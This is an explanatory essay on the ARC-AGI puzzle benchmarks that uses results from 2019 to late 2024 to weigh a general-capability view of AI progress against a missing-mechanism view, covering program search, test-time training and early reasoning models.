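# ARC-AGI results as a test of general-factor and missing-ingredient views of AI progress

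## What ARC tests, and what each view of AI progress predicts

ARC-AGI, short for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence, is a series of puzzle benchmarks for AI systems. It is unrelated to the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, a science quiz also called ARC. The computer scientist François Chollet published the first generation, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026 with small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the series and an annual competition on it, tries to make each generation easy for people and hard for AI. Its *ARC-AGI Series* describes this principle as the core of the design.

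For five years AI systems did badly at ARC-AGI puzzles while they improved quickly elsewhere, and then their scores rose steeply. One explanation is the general-factor view, that a single underlying capability drives most benchmark scores, so AI will catch up in domains where it lags as that capability grows. Another is the missing-ingredient view, that AI lags in a domain because it lacks a specific mechanism, and general improvement does not help until somebody adds it. ARC-AGI is a good test case because it grew out of criticism of deep learning by Chollet, a leading proponent of the missing-ingredient view, who chose the puzzles himself.

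### A puzzle, and who gets to see it

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei et al., 2026), a survey of 82 approaches to the benchmark, reproduces a typical task. The solver sees two example pairs of coloured grids. In each pair, the input grid contains red line segments, and in the output grid a cyan diamond surrounds each segment, symmetrical about the line. A third input grid also has red segments, but its output is missing. The rule is not stated, so the solver has to notice that the segments act as axes of reflection, work out the size of each diamond, and fill in the missing grid. The scoring gives no partial credit, so one wrong cell makes the answer wrong.

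Other tasks follow the same format with different rules. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell takes one of ten values (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025, *ARC Prize 2024*). Each task has at least two demonstration pairs (the median is three) and one or more test inputs. The solver gets two attempts at each test input. People see the values as colours, while language models usually get the same grids as arrays of integers.

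ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 tasks in four sets. Anyone can download the 400 public training tasks, which are fairly easy and introduce the format, and the 400 harder public evaluation tasks. ARC Prize scores competition entries on a private set of 100 tasks, and the entries must run without internet access. That rule excludes commercial models, which run on their owners' servers, so in mid-2024 ARC Prize added a semi-private set of 100 tasks for testing them. The set is only semi-private because each test sends the tasks to an outside company. ARC Prize asks those companies to agree to keep no data. It also tracks the gap between scores on the public and semi-private sets, because a narrowing gap may mean the semi-private tasks have leaked.

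An ARC score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which task set it comes from. The designers meant the evaluation sets to be equally hard, but ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* reports evidence that the public set is easier than the private one. With the same prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 9% on the public evaluation tasks and 5% on the semi-private ones. Competitors also submitted to the same 100 private tasks for years, and each of the roughly 10,000 scores they received revealed a little about those hidden tasks. For the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) enlarged the semi-private and private sets to 120 tasks each and matched the evaluation sets so that average human accuracy differs by at most one percentage point between them.

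"Easy for people" can mean that the average person can solve a task or that at least one person can. Two people tried the original private tasks and scored 97% and 98%, and between them they solved every one. Researchers at New York University gave each public evaluation task to ten online workers, and for 99% of the tasks, at least one worker found the solution. The average person does worse. An earlier estimate, from parts of the training set, was about 85%. So a system can beat the average person and still fail puzzles that some untrained person finds easy.

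### Intelligence as efficiency

Chollet published the puzzles with a definition of intelligence that explains most of their design. He distinguishes skill, which is how well a system performs a task, from intelligence, which is how efficiently it acquires skill over a range of tasks. This efficiency depends on what the system knew beforehand (its priors), how much relevant material it has seen (its experience), and how far the new situations lie from the old ones (generalisation difficulty). Roughly, a system counts as more intelligent if it reaches the same skill on harder generalisations from less knowledge and less practice.

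Suppose two systems each solve half of a set of puzzles. One has seen only three examples of each puzzle and nothing like it before, while the other first practised on a million similar puzzles. They are equally skilled, but on Chollet's definition the first is much more intelligent. ARC Prize describes developers of systems like the second as able to "buy" skill with data. Psychologists make a related distinction between fluid intelligence, the ability to work out a new kind of problem from little experience, and crystallised intelligence, which draws on knowledge already held.

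To measure fluid intelligence, ARC has to hold priors and experience roughly constant. It limits experience by giving only a few demonstrations, and it limits priors by confining the tasks to what the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls core knowledge, concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four. These are the persistence and cohesion of objects, the idea that agents have goals, counting and small-number arithmetic, and basic geometry and topology such as symmetry and connectedness. A puzzle about shapes should handicap nobody, whereas one in written English would handicap a person who speaks no English or an AI system that wasn't trained on English text.

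ARC's weakness is that its score measures skill, as the number of puzzles solved. The score reflects efficiency only while the limits on priors and experience hold, and a benchmark cannot control how developers prepare a system before the test. Melanie Mitchell's *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) lists three assumptions that had made ARC attractive to her: a solver needs no extensive training on the domain, needs only a few examples per task, and should use little computation. The best systems of 2024 broke all three assumptions. They trained on enlarged collections of ARC-like tasks, created extra training data from each puzzle's demonstrations, and generated large numbers of candidate answers.

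*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that tying intelligence so closely to one class of abstraction puzzle risks measuring only aptitude at that class. If ARC measures only skill at coloured-grid puzzles, then both the earlier low scores and the later high scores are weak evidence about general capability.

### Three ways to get more out of a model

The dispute over the scores involves two kinds of language model. A base model answers directly, without a trained stage of extended reasoning. A reasoning model has learned, through reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before it answers. Test-time compute is the computation a system uses on a problem after training.

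The amounts vary widely. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or a piece of one), while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a setting that reasons longer, used 138,000. A system can also use test-time compute for methods other than a chain of thought. In test-time training, it updates the model's weights on the examples from the puzzle it is about to solve. In program synthesis, it searches for a program that turns every example input into its output, then runs that program on the test input. In a refinement loop, it proposes a solution, checks it against the examples and revises it.

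Any method that searches can score higher if it searches longer. Chollet and colleagues therefore concluded in their report on the 2024 competition that a score measures an approach together with its compute budget. They estimated that one 2024 approach, in which GPT-4o wrote candidate Python programs, could reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it generated and checked about 100 million programs per puzzle.

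### The general-factor view as a formula

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a collaboration between the research organisation Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, put models and benchmarks on a single scale. Each model has a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and the expected score depends on the difference:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. When C equals D, the score is 50%. The slope α depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, α is large, and a small increase in C takes a model from failing nearly all of them to passing nearly all of them.

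As an example with invented numbers, suppose α is 0.2, one benchmark has D = 150, and a harder successor has D = 170.

| Capability C | Score on the benchmark with D = 150 | Score on the successor with D = 170 |
|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0% | 0% |
| 130 | 2% | 0% |
| 140 | 12% | 0% |
| 150 | 50% | 2% |
| 160 | 88% | 12% |
| 170 | 98% | 50% |
| 180 | 100% | 88% |

Suppose that C rises by ten points every year. The models improve steadily, but their scores on the first benchmark stay near zero for years, climb from 12% to 88% in two years, and then level off near 100%. Going from C = 100 to C = 130 adds only two solved puzzles in a set of 100. With a steeper slope of 0.4, the score rises from 2% at C = 140 to 98% at C = 160 over the same two years. Epoch AI, which uses the same kind of curve for its index of model capability, expects benchmarks with steep curves to saturate quickly for this reason.

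The formula assumes that a single number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they chose the formula for simplicity and to see whether it would be informative. The assumption has some empirical support. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and its *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found one large component in the scores and a much smaller second one.

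D is hard to estimate from scores near zero, which is a worse problem for testing the view. A model with C = 130 that scores 2% fits a benchmark with D = 150 and α = 0.2 as well as one with D = 170 and α = 0.1, but in the second case C must rise by 40 points rather than 20 to reach a score of 50%. Ho and colleagues have this problem with the newest benchmarks in their data, which few models do well on, and they think their method overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks. During a flat period, the general-factor view therefore implies that the score will eventually rise but gives no good estimate of when, so the view is hard to refute before the rise.

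### The missing-ingredient view and the flat line

The missing-ingredient view starts from how a conventional neural network works. Training fixes the weights, and the network then handles each new input by relating it to what it saw in training. Chollet and colleagues argue in the report on the 2024 competition that such a network cannot grasp a truly new task, because it cannot adapt or recombine what it knows when the task arrives. More data and parameters give it more skills, but each skill still needs training data for its task.

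The best argument for the missing-ingredient view is that ARC scores stayed flat as models grew. Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000, according to Chollet and colleagues in the ARC-AGI-2 paper, while the best ARC-AGI-1 scores stayed around 34%. If solving the puzzles took general capability, that much growth should have raised the scores.

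This comparison is loose because it sets the growth of language models against a flat score that came mostly from other systems. The 34% is the best result of any method, and until 2024 the leading methods were program searches not built around a large language model. Chollet has also made the argument using only language models. The Decoder reports him pointing out that models up to GPT-4.5 grew massively but reached only about 10%, while people score above 95%.

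A defender of the general-factor view can explain the low scores with the S-curve, which implies that scores on a hard enough benchmark will stay low even after huge growth. On the invented benchmark above, a model that scores 10% is at the start of the curve's steep part, 11 points of C short of the half-way mark. But this explanation needs D to be very high for puzzles that rest on the concepts of a four-year-old, so D has to mean difficulty for this kind of machine rather than for a person. That leaves open why these puzzles in particular are so hard for such machines, which the missing-ingredient view claims to explain.

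The two views can predict the same pattern when scores are plotted over time. Suppose a mechanism is missing, and without it the first invented benchmark behaves as if D were 200. A model with C = 160 then scores about 0.03%. With the mechanism, D falls to 150 and the same model scores 88%. The plot shows a flat line and then a jump, as before. Their predictions differ when scores are plotted against general capability, with C estimated from benchmarks other than ARC. All systems lie near one S-curve on the general-factor view, while the missing-ingredient view implies two curves, with systems of equal general capability scoring very differently depending on whether they have the mechanism.

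### Three readings and four predictions

The two views give three readings of the ARC record. The general-factor view gives the first, threshold catch-up, in which scores stay near zero until general capability reaches the benchmark's difficulty, then rise fast. The other two are versions of the missing-ingredient view. In the targeted test-time compute reading, the ingredient has been found, and scores rose because systems got search, reasoning or training at test time, often tuned on similar puzzles. In the persisting gap reading, systems still lack human-like abstraction even where they score well, and each solved benchmark is followed by another that people pass and AI fails. The three readings differ on four points.

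| | Threshold catch-up | Targeted test-time compute | Persisting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do ARC scores track general capability? | Closely, on one curve for all kinds of system | Loosely; the method matters more | On old versions at most; capable models still start near zero on new ones |
| Does success carry over to the next version? | After a drop, scores rise again as models improve, with no special method | As far as the search and the practice fit the new puzzles | No; every method drops steeply while people still pass |
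| How much does ARC-specific training matter? | Little | A lot | A lot, and altered puzzles expose it |
| How much does test-time compute matter? | Somewhat, and less with each model generation | It largely decides the score | It raises scores at a cost that shows the inefficiency |

Small specialised systems are evidence against the idea that ARC scores track general capability. CompressARC, a network with 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights, trains only on the puzzle it is solving and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks, but it can do nothing else. A supporter of threshold catch-up has to restrict the claim to general-purpose models. This is reasonable, but it leaves the weaker claim that general capability is enough for ARC, rather than required for it.

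Vahdati and colleagues call the move from one version to the next the critical diagnostic. In results up to February 2026, they found that scores for program synthesis, neural networks and hybrids of the two all fell by a factor of two to three between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and they inferred a fundamental limit in combining known rules in new ways. The drop alone does not establish such a limit. In the invented table, a model with C = 160 falls from 88% to 12% because the newer version is harder, even though the model has no missing ingredient. The two explanations can be distinguished by how soon scores recover and whether recovery requires a new method.

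ARC Prize also looks for tasks that people pass and AI fails, so the existence of another such benchmark is weak evidence that AI lacks something fundamental. In December 2024 Chollet set a more demanding criterion, writing that artificial general intelligence will have arrived once nobody can make such tasks any more. By that standard, the test of the persisting-gap reading is how hard it is to find new tasks of this kind and how long AI keeps failing them.

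Outsiders can't easily tell how much a model has trained on ARC puzzles. The rules permit some training, since the public training set exists to teach the format. But when ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think with a prompt that mentioned neither ARC nor colours, the model's reasoning referred to the integers in the grids by ARC's colour names, such as green for 3 and magenta for 6. Chollet and colleagues take this as strong evidence that ARC data are well represented in the underlying model, but they cannot say how much the data help or whether they were included on purpose. Practice on thousands of rules might help a model solve the hidden puzzles if their rules are similar, though knowing the colour code alone would not.

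One remedy is to change the puzzles. Mitchell recalls a neural network that played the video game Breakout very well but did dramatically worse when researchers moved the paddle up by a few pixels. It had apparently learned to map pixels to moves without any concept of a paddle. She proposes the same kind of test for ARC, using variants of a solved task, other tasks built on the same concept, and the same concept in another domain. *PotARCin* (2026) applies the idea to ARC-AGI-1 and tests whether a model that solved a puzzle has learned a rule it can reuse on closely related ones. Threshold catch-up predicts that strong models will pass such tests, while the persisting-gap reading predicts that they will fail more often than their ARC scores suggest.

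The targeted test-time compute view predicts that a single model's scores will vary widely with its compute budget, while the threshold catch-up view predicts that scores will rise steadily across successive models given the same budget. Many published comparisons change both the model and the budget, so they cannot be used to distinguish the two views.

The readings can also each be partly true. Suppose a single proposal from a model solves a puzzle with probability p, and the system draws n independent proposals and can recognise a correct one by checking it against the examples. It then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a thousand proposals, a model with p = 0.001% has about a 1% chance of success, and a model with p = 0.1% has about a 63% chance. With a single proposal, both models almost always fail, so the hundredfold gain in p makes a noticeable difference only when combined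 with search, and search helps little when p is at the lower value. Practice on similar puzzles also raises p, so it is a third possible cause of higher scores. If a puzzle requires an idea the model never proposes, p is zero and drawing more proposals doesn't help. A new version of the benchmark could consist largely of such puzzles even when the old one is close to solved.

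## 2019 to November 2024: low scores, and the claim that language models could not abstract

The first contest on ARC-AGI-1 ran in 2020 on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with about $20,000 in prizes. The winner, known as Icecuber, scored 20% on the private tasks with a program that used no neural network. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (Cole and Osman, 2025) describes its method as a brute-force search. The program had a list of simple operations, each of which turns one grid, or a piece of one, into another. It applied these operations to the example inputs and kept applying them to the results until some combination of steps produced the example outputs. Then it ran the same steps on the test input.

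People also tried GPT-3, which OpenAI released around the same time, on the public tasks. It scored zero, as Chollet told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles* (2024).

Two more contests followed in 2022 and 2023, and by early 2024 the best private score was about 34% (published figures range from 33% to 35%). Program searches like Icecuber's were still close to the top, but the leading entry was a language model with only 240 million parameters. Jack Cole had trained it on artificial ARC puzzles, and it continued training during the test. An early version of his system had won the 2023 contest.

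Large general-purpose models did much worse. In a study cited by Cole and Osman, Mirchandani and colleagues gave whole tasks to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as text and got 6.75% on the public evaluation tasks. In 2024 GPT-4o scored 9% on those tasks and 5% on the semi-private tasks, while Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21% and 14%.

General-purpose models had low scores, but their scores were rising, while the best contest entries stayed at 34%. The models went from solving none of the public tasks to solving a fifth of them in four years, which looks like the start of an S-curve, as threshold catch-up predicts. But the public tasks are poor evidence for this because the models may have seen them in training. Anyone could download the tasks from the code-sharing site GitHub, and Chollet pointed out to Patel that developers train their models on GitHub. Researchers also wrote the puzzles out in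 different ways, which may have affected the results. GPT-4 solved 23 of the 50 easiest tasks when one team described the grids to it in terms of objects.

### Memorise, fetch, apply

Chollet explained the low scores in the interview with Patel, released in June 2024 on the day he and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, launched ARC Prize. In his account, a language model is a very large curve fitted to its training data. Because it has to fit so much data with a limited number of parameters, it stores small, reusable programs, meaning any procedures for getting from a kind of question to its answer. When a new question comes in, the model retrieves a matching program, fills in the new values and applies it.

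Models can solve many benchmarks by applying memorised solution templates. The leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which Chollet called a memorisation benchmark because a finite stock of templates covers it. ARC puzzles are meant to match no memorised template, so the solver has to assemble a new program from pieces of old ones. Chollet said language models do this very poorly. He didn't attribute this to a lack of knowledge, since the models have far more of it than a child who can solve the puzzles, or to the complexity of the answers, since a short, simple Python program can solve an ARC task.

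Chollet gave an example from outside ARC. A Caesar cipher shifts each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said that language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in examples online, but failed at a shift of nine. The rule is no harder for nine than for three, so he inferred that the models had stored particular cases rather than the general rule. He cited no experiment to support this.

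Another possible explanation for the low ARC scores is that the models couldn't make sense of a picture written out as a string of digits. Chollet replied that a language model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks does fine on small variations of them. It can therefore read the grids and carry out the solutions, which leaves the unfamiliarity of the tasks as the obstacle. Cole and Osman attribute some of the failures to small errors, where a model identifies the right transformation but gets a cell or two wrong. Low scores therefore include both failures to find the rule and failures to apply it, and only the first kind bears on Chollet's argument.

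Chollet said that GPT-4 had more skills than its predecessors but generalised to the same degree. He also doubted that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year. OpenAI's o3 results tested that forecast six months later.

A high score would not have changed his mind if developers had generated hundreds of millions of ARC-like puzzles and trained the model on them. He said the practice puzzles would overlap enough with the test for a model to score highly from memory. He wanted to see 80% from a model whose developers had not tried to anticipate the test set in its training data. That condition follows from his definition of intelligence, but outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model meets it, so they could not easily use a high score to refute him. According to *Francois Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI*, a forum post about one of his talks, he similarly attributed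 apparent improvements in the models' other weak areas to brittle fixes by human annotators.

Chollet also described what he thought was the missing ingredient, a search through explicit programs guided by a neural network. Ordinary neural network training needs a great deal of data, but it finds solutions efficiently because at every step it gets a signal about which way to go. Program search can pick out the right program from two or three examples, but the number of candidates grows very quickly with the program's length. Searches on ARC typically used between 100 and 200 basic operations. With 150 operations, there are 22,500 chains of two steps and about 76 billion chains of five. The neural network would suggest which steps to try, much as a chess player's intuition narrows down the moves worth calculating.

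### The replies of those who expected scale to work

Patel had been asking researchers who were optimistic about language models why the models did so badly on ARC. He found their explanations "somewhat contrived" but put them to Chollet.

Several of Patel's arguments were that language models were the right approach but were not yet advanced enough. He said that people vary widely on tests like this, and that everyone agrees even the low scorers have general intelligence. He also suggested that a model that failed might be too small, since language models had fewer than a trillion parameters, while a human brain has perhaps 10 to 30 trillion synapses. As evidence that size improves generalisation, he cited Google's Gemini 1.5, which could translate a language with fewer than 200 living speakers after reading a dictionary and a grammar book. Chollet assumed that the model had found a suitable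 template in its vast training data and reused it.

That answer could explain away almost any success. Patel complained that when a child learns algebra, we say the child has learned it, but when a model does the same, Chollet calls it memorisation. This is partly why ARC became so important to the argument. Chollet could say that if Patel were right, language models would do well on its puzzles, which are simple and were new to them. They didn't, and Patel conceded that this was a fair point.

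Patel's argument from other benchmarks resembles threshold catch-up. He described a chart in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 that tracked how often models solved a set of coding problems. A small model might get a problem right once in 1,000 tries, a larger one once in 100, and a still larger one once in ten, and soon after that the benchmark was solved. A score that counts only reliable success would stay near zero for most of that time. Patel asked why ARC should be different, and Chollet answered that it was an empirical question.

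The results up to that point could hardly settle the question, because contest entries had to run offline on a single modest graphics processor, which ruled out the biggest models. Patel noted that frontier models were about a thousand times the size of Cole's, and he suggested that Cole needed so much artificial training data only because his model was so small. Patel also expected models with built-in vision to do better than models reading strings of digits. Cole and Osman cite early evidence against this, a comparison on a simplified set of ARC puzzles in which GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, did not do significantly better than GPT-4.

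Both sides accepted that language models were missing something. Patel said that many people who believed in scaling also thought models needed something extra at test time, such as a variable amount of computation or reinforcement learning on chains of reasoning. They expected this to be fairly easy to add to a large model, because the model would already have learned the necessary representations. Chollet thought it was the hard part, and said of it, "It is everything." The two sides disagreed about how hard it would be to add and whether it would work only on top of a very large model. The methods of the following months are evidence on both questions.

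### Thousands of programs from GPT-4o

Two of Patel's friends, Ryan and Buck, stayed up the night before the interview trying to get Anthropic's Claude Opus to solve ARC puzzles, and reported 25% on the public tasks. They showed the model other ARC tasks with the reasoning written out, formatted the grids to suit how it processes text, and had it write Python code for the transformation.

Ryan Greenblatt then developed the same idea with GPT-4o. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) describes the procedure. For each task, GPT-4o writes 2,048 programs, each meant to turn every input grid into its output grid. An ordinary computer then runs each program on the demonstration pairs, whose answers are known, and discards those that get any wrong. A program that passes produces the answer for the test input. Greenblatt's write-up has 50% in its title, but ARC Prize's leaderboard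 lists 43% on the semi-private tasks and 42% on the public ones.

GPT-4o alone had scored 5% on the semi-private tasks. Greenblatt did not change the model's weights, so GPT-4o could already produce a correct program for roughly two-fifths of the puzzles, though very rarely. By the formula for repeated proposals in the previous section, a model that succeeds on 0.034% of single tries has an even chance of solving a puzzle in 2,048 tries, but would score about zero with one try per puzzle. Patel had described the same pattern in the coding benchmark. It counts against the strongest version of Chollet's claim, that language models cannot put together a new program at all.

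Greenblatt's result doesn't count much against the weaker claim that language models are very bad at abstraction. ARC Prize remarked that people don't generate thousands of solutions, but see a handful of possibilities and check those. Greenblatt also found that accuracy rose linearly as the number of samples grew exponentially, so each extra point took more samples than the last. ARC Prize estimated that the method would need more than 100 million programs per task to reach its 85% target, which implies a gain of about 2.7 percentage points per doubling of samples.

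Checking programs against the examples can also fail, because a wrong rule can fit two or three pairs by accident. In *Combining Induction and Transduction for Abstract Reasoning*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) found that about 9% of their own model's programs that passed the check gave a wrong answer on the test input. For about half of the affected puzzles, most of the programs that passed still gave the right answer, so a majority vote would have removed the error.

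Jeremy Berman, who runs a start-up called Params, replaced blind sampling with a refinement loop. According to ARC Prize's *2024 Progress on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a batch of Python functions, which Berman's software scored on the demonstration pairs. The software then prompted Claude for variations on the best functions and repeated the cycle. It kept some variety among the candidates so that they would not all converge on one mistaken idea. With at most 500 functions per task, Berman scored 53.6% on the semi-private tasks, compared with 14% for Claude alone.

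Berman beat Greenblatt with a quarter of the programs, but he also started from a better model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the loop's contribution. The effects of model and method can be roughly compared with the logistic formula, which places a score s at ln(s/(1 − s)) on the S-curve. Replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises the score from 5% to 14% and moves the position by 1.1. Adding Greenblatt's search to GPT-4o moves it by 2.7, and adding Berman's to Claude moves it by 2.0. In both cases search moved the position more than the change of model did. These numbers are approximate because the scores come from only 100 tasks and the models on their own had one attempt at each.

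### Training on the puzzle during the test

Cole's team reached the top of the contest with a different method, which they call test-time fine-tuning and most others call test-time training. The model learns from each puzzle before answering it. This is hard because a puzzle has only about three solved examples, which the model has to turn into enough practice material.

If a puzzle's examples are A, B and C, hiding the output of C creates a smaller puzzle with A and B as demonstrations and a known answer. Doing the same with A and with B gives three practice puzzles in total. The two demonstrations in each can come in either order, which makes six. Each of those can be rotated and flipped into eight versions, including the original, which makes 48. Swapping the colours consistently throughout a puzzle multiplies the number again. These changes may rotate, flip or recolour the underlying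 rule, but they don't otherwise alter it.

The model trains briefly on this material and then attempts the real test input several times, on rotated and flipped versions of the puzzle. The software turns each answer back to the original orientation and favors the answers that appear most often. Cole and Osman think this voting works because there are many ways to be wrong and only one way to be right, so the correct answer tends to recur more often than any particular mistake.

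They measured how much each step contributed on the private tasks, using three sizes of LongT5, a Google language model. The base model was trained on all of their ARC training data, and the small and large models on about a tenth of it.

| Model | Single answer | With voting | With test-time training and voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, a tenth of the training data | 0% | 5% | 12% |
| Base, all the training data | 5% | 13% | 39% |
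| Large, a tenth of the training data | 10% | 18% | 26% |

Chollet had said in the interview that Cole's system would get 1% or 2% without test-time fine-tuning. The base model got 5%, and 13% with voting, but he was right that most of the system's points came from test-time fine-tuning.

The table also gives some support to the general-factor view. Without test-time training, scores rise with model size, and the large model beats the base model despite having far less practice on ARC. Its lead on single answers is only five tasks out of 100, however, so this is weak evidence. With test-time training, the order reverses. Cole and Osman conclude that heavy practice on ARC puzzles is necessary to get the full benefit of test-time training. They think this practice teaches general habits, such as preferring simple transformations and checking a guess against every example, rather than merely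 leaking solutions.

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues examined the method in more detail, using Meta's Llama models, in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* (2024). They trained a small set of additional weights separately for each puzzle and left the main model's weights unchanged. They chose answers by voting in two rounds. The first round picked the three most common answers within each type of transformation, and the second picked the two most common overall, one for each permitted attempt.

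In experiments on 80 public tasks, a model with one billion parameters solved none without ARC training. Fine-tuning on artificial ARC puzzles raised its score to 5%, and test-time training raised it further to 29%. In relative terms, the final score fell by more than half without the rotations, flips and colour swaps, by 38% when the model trained on example pairs one at a time instead of arranged as small puzzles, and by 24% when all the puzzles shared one set of additional weights. The last result suggests that what the model learns from one puzzle interferes with the next. On all 400 public tasks, the method raised the score of a model with eight billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1%.

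These results support the missing-ingredient view, since the same network does much better once it can adapt to each task. They do not support a pure form of it, because the ingredient, learning at test time, worked only in models already fine-tuned on ARC. Akyürek and colleagues also tried the method without any preliminary fine-tuning on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied language and reasoning tasks, and the average score rose from 50.5% to 57.8%. The biggest gains came on tasks such as matching brackets and ordering adjectives, while the score for evaluating logical expressions fell from 85.7% to 80.4%. Learning at test time can therefore help outside ARC, but it helped far more on ARC than on a benchmark where the model was already competent.

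### Writing the rule down or guessing the answer

The approach using Python programs solves a puzzle by induction, finding an explicit rule that explains the examples and then applying it. The approach using test-time training relies on transduction, predicting the output grid directly. Li and colleagues asked whether induction and transduction succeed on the same puzzles.

To make the comparison fair, the researchers trained both kinds of solver from the same Llama model on the same problems. The inductive solver learned to write the program behind a puzzle, while the transductive solver learned to fill in the missing grid. To create the problems, the researchers first wrote 100 Python programs by hand, and later expanded the set to 160. Each program solved one ARC training task and could generate new input grids for it. A larger language model mixed and altered these programs to produce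 new puzzles, eventually 400,000 of them.

In one version of the experiment, the inductive solver scored 18.8% on the public evaluation tasks, with 2,048 programs per task, and the transductive solver scored 15.3%. Each solver failed most of the tasks that the other solved. When Li and colleagues retrained the solvers from different random starting points, each kind solved much the same tasks as before, so the difference was not due to luck. Induction did better on tasks that required exact calculation or several concepts at once, and transduction did better on fuzzier visual patterns.

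The two are easy to combine because programs, unlike direct guesses, can be checked against the demonstrations. The combined system samples programs first and, if one reproduces all the demonstrations, uses its output. Otherwise it uses the direct guess. The combined system scored 26.5% in the same experiment.

Akyürek's team at MIT and Li's at Cornell then combined their methods. Test-time training narrowed the gap between the two kinds of solver. The Cornell team's transductive model solved 42.2% of the puzzles that the team's program writer could solve, and 73.5% once the MIT version of test-time training was added. A network that never writes down a rule can thus solve many of the same puzzles as the program writer, provided it can train on the examples. The joint system scored about 62% on the public tasks (61.9% in the text of Akyürek's paper and 62.8% in its table), slightly above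 the human average of 60.2% from the study the paper cites.

On the semi-private tasks it scored 47.5%. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that these tasks differ more from the training material than the public ones do. They also say that they tuned their settings on 80 of the public tasks and that Llama's original training data might have included the public tasks. Greenblatt's sampling scored about the same on both sets.

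### ARC Prize 2024

The 2024 contest offered more than $1 million, including $500,000 for the first team to reach 85%. Knoop expected the puzzles to remain unsolved for years. By the time the contest closed in November, 1,430 teams had submitted 17,789 entries, according to ARC Prize's announcement of the winners (2024). Nobody reached 85%, but the best score on the private test set rose from 33% to 55.5%.

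MindsAI, the team of Cole, Osman and Michael Hodel, scored the 55.5%. They did not publish their code, which the rules required of anyone claiming a prize, so first place went to the ARChitects with 53.5%. Both scores are cited as the contest's result. Cole and Osman also report a best private score of 58% in 2024, from a version with more ARC training and other improvements.

ARC Prize ran a second leaderboard for systems that used commercial models over the internet. The table puts the leading results side by side.

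| System | Method | Hidden tasks | Public evaluation tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MindsAI | Small language model with test-time training | 55.5% (private) | – |
| ARChitects | Language model adapted at test time | 53.5% (private) | – |
| Berman | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, evolving programs | 53.6% (semi-private) | 58.5% |
| MIT and Cornell | Sampled programs plus test-time training | 47.5% (semi-private) | 62.8% |
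| Greenblatt | GPT-4o, 2,048 sampled programs | 43% (semi-private) | 42% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | One direct answer | 14% (semi-private) | 21% |
| GPT-4o | One direct answer | 5% (semi-private) | 9% |

Every system above 40% either searched or trained during the test. Chollet and colleagues say the same of all the top teams in the contest. ARC Prize was surprised that the commercial models had no advantage, even though the second leaderboard allowed about 1,000 times as much computation. A model small enough to run on the contest's hardware did as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet paired with a good search procedure. The two leaderboards used different hidden tasks, so a gap of a few points between them means little, but a large advantage for the bigger models would have been visible.

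These results bear on the two questions left over from the interview. Test-time adaptation was easy to add. Greenblatt's version put an existing model in a loop with a check that any computer can run, and it multiplied the model's score by eight. That supports the people Patel was speaking for. But they had supposed that adaptation needed a frontier model, and it didn't, at least when the small model had been trained on ARC. Even with adaptation, the best systems were still about 30 points short of the 85% target.

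### o1 and general reasoning

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. This was the kind of addition the optimists had described to Patel, and as far as anyone outside OpenAI knew, nothing about it was specific to ARC. ARC Prize tested o1-preview within a day of getting access, with the same prompt it had used for GPT-4o.

OpenAI's o1-preview scored 18% on the semi-private tasks and 21.2% on the public ones. The smaller o1-mini scored 9.5% and 12.8%. o1-preview was a large improvement on GPT-4o's 5% but only a small one on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solving four more semi-private tasks and tying on the public set. It took 4.2 minutes per task, compared with Claude's 0.3, and needed 70 hours for the 400 public tasks. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December, and Chollet and colleagues later listed o1-pro, at its low setting, at 23.3% on the semi-private tasks.

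In September, ARC Prize extended Chollet's argument to explain why o1 scored modestly on ARC-AGI despite doing so well in mathematics and programming contests. It said that older models had memorised answers, whereas o1 had memorised patterns of reasoning. It could reuse these patterns but not invent new ones. By December the organisation had become more enthusiastic, although the measured scores had hardly changed. Knoop called o1 the biggest leap in generalisation in any commercial model since GPT-2, and said that progress towards artificial general intelligence, which had stalled before the summer, had resumed.

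By sampling from GPT-4o and checking the samples against the examples, Greenblatt got 43%, more than twice o1-preview's score. So in late 2024, a crude search built for this format beat a general improvement in reasoning, as the targeted test-time compute reading would predict. But o1-preview was the first model of its kind, and one early result could not show how far general reasoning training would go.

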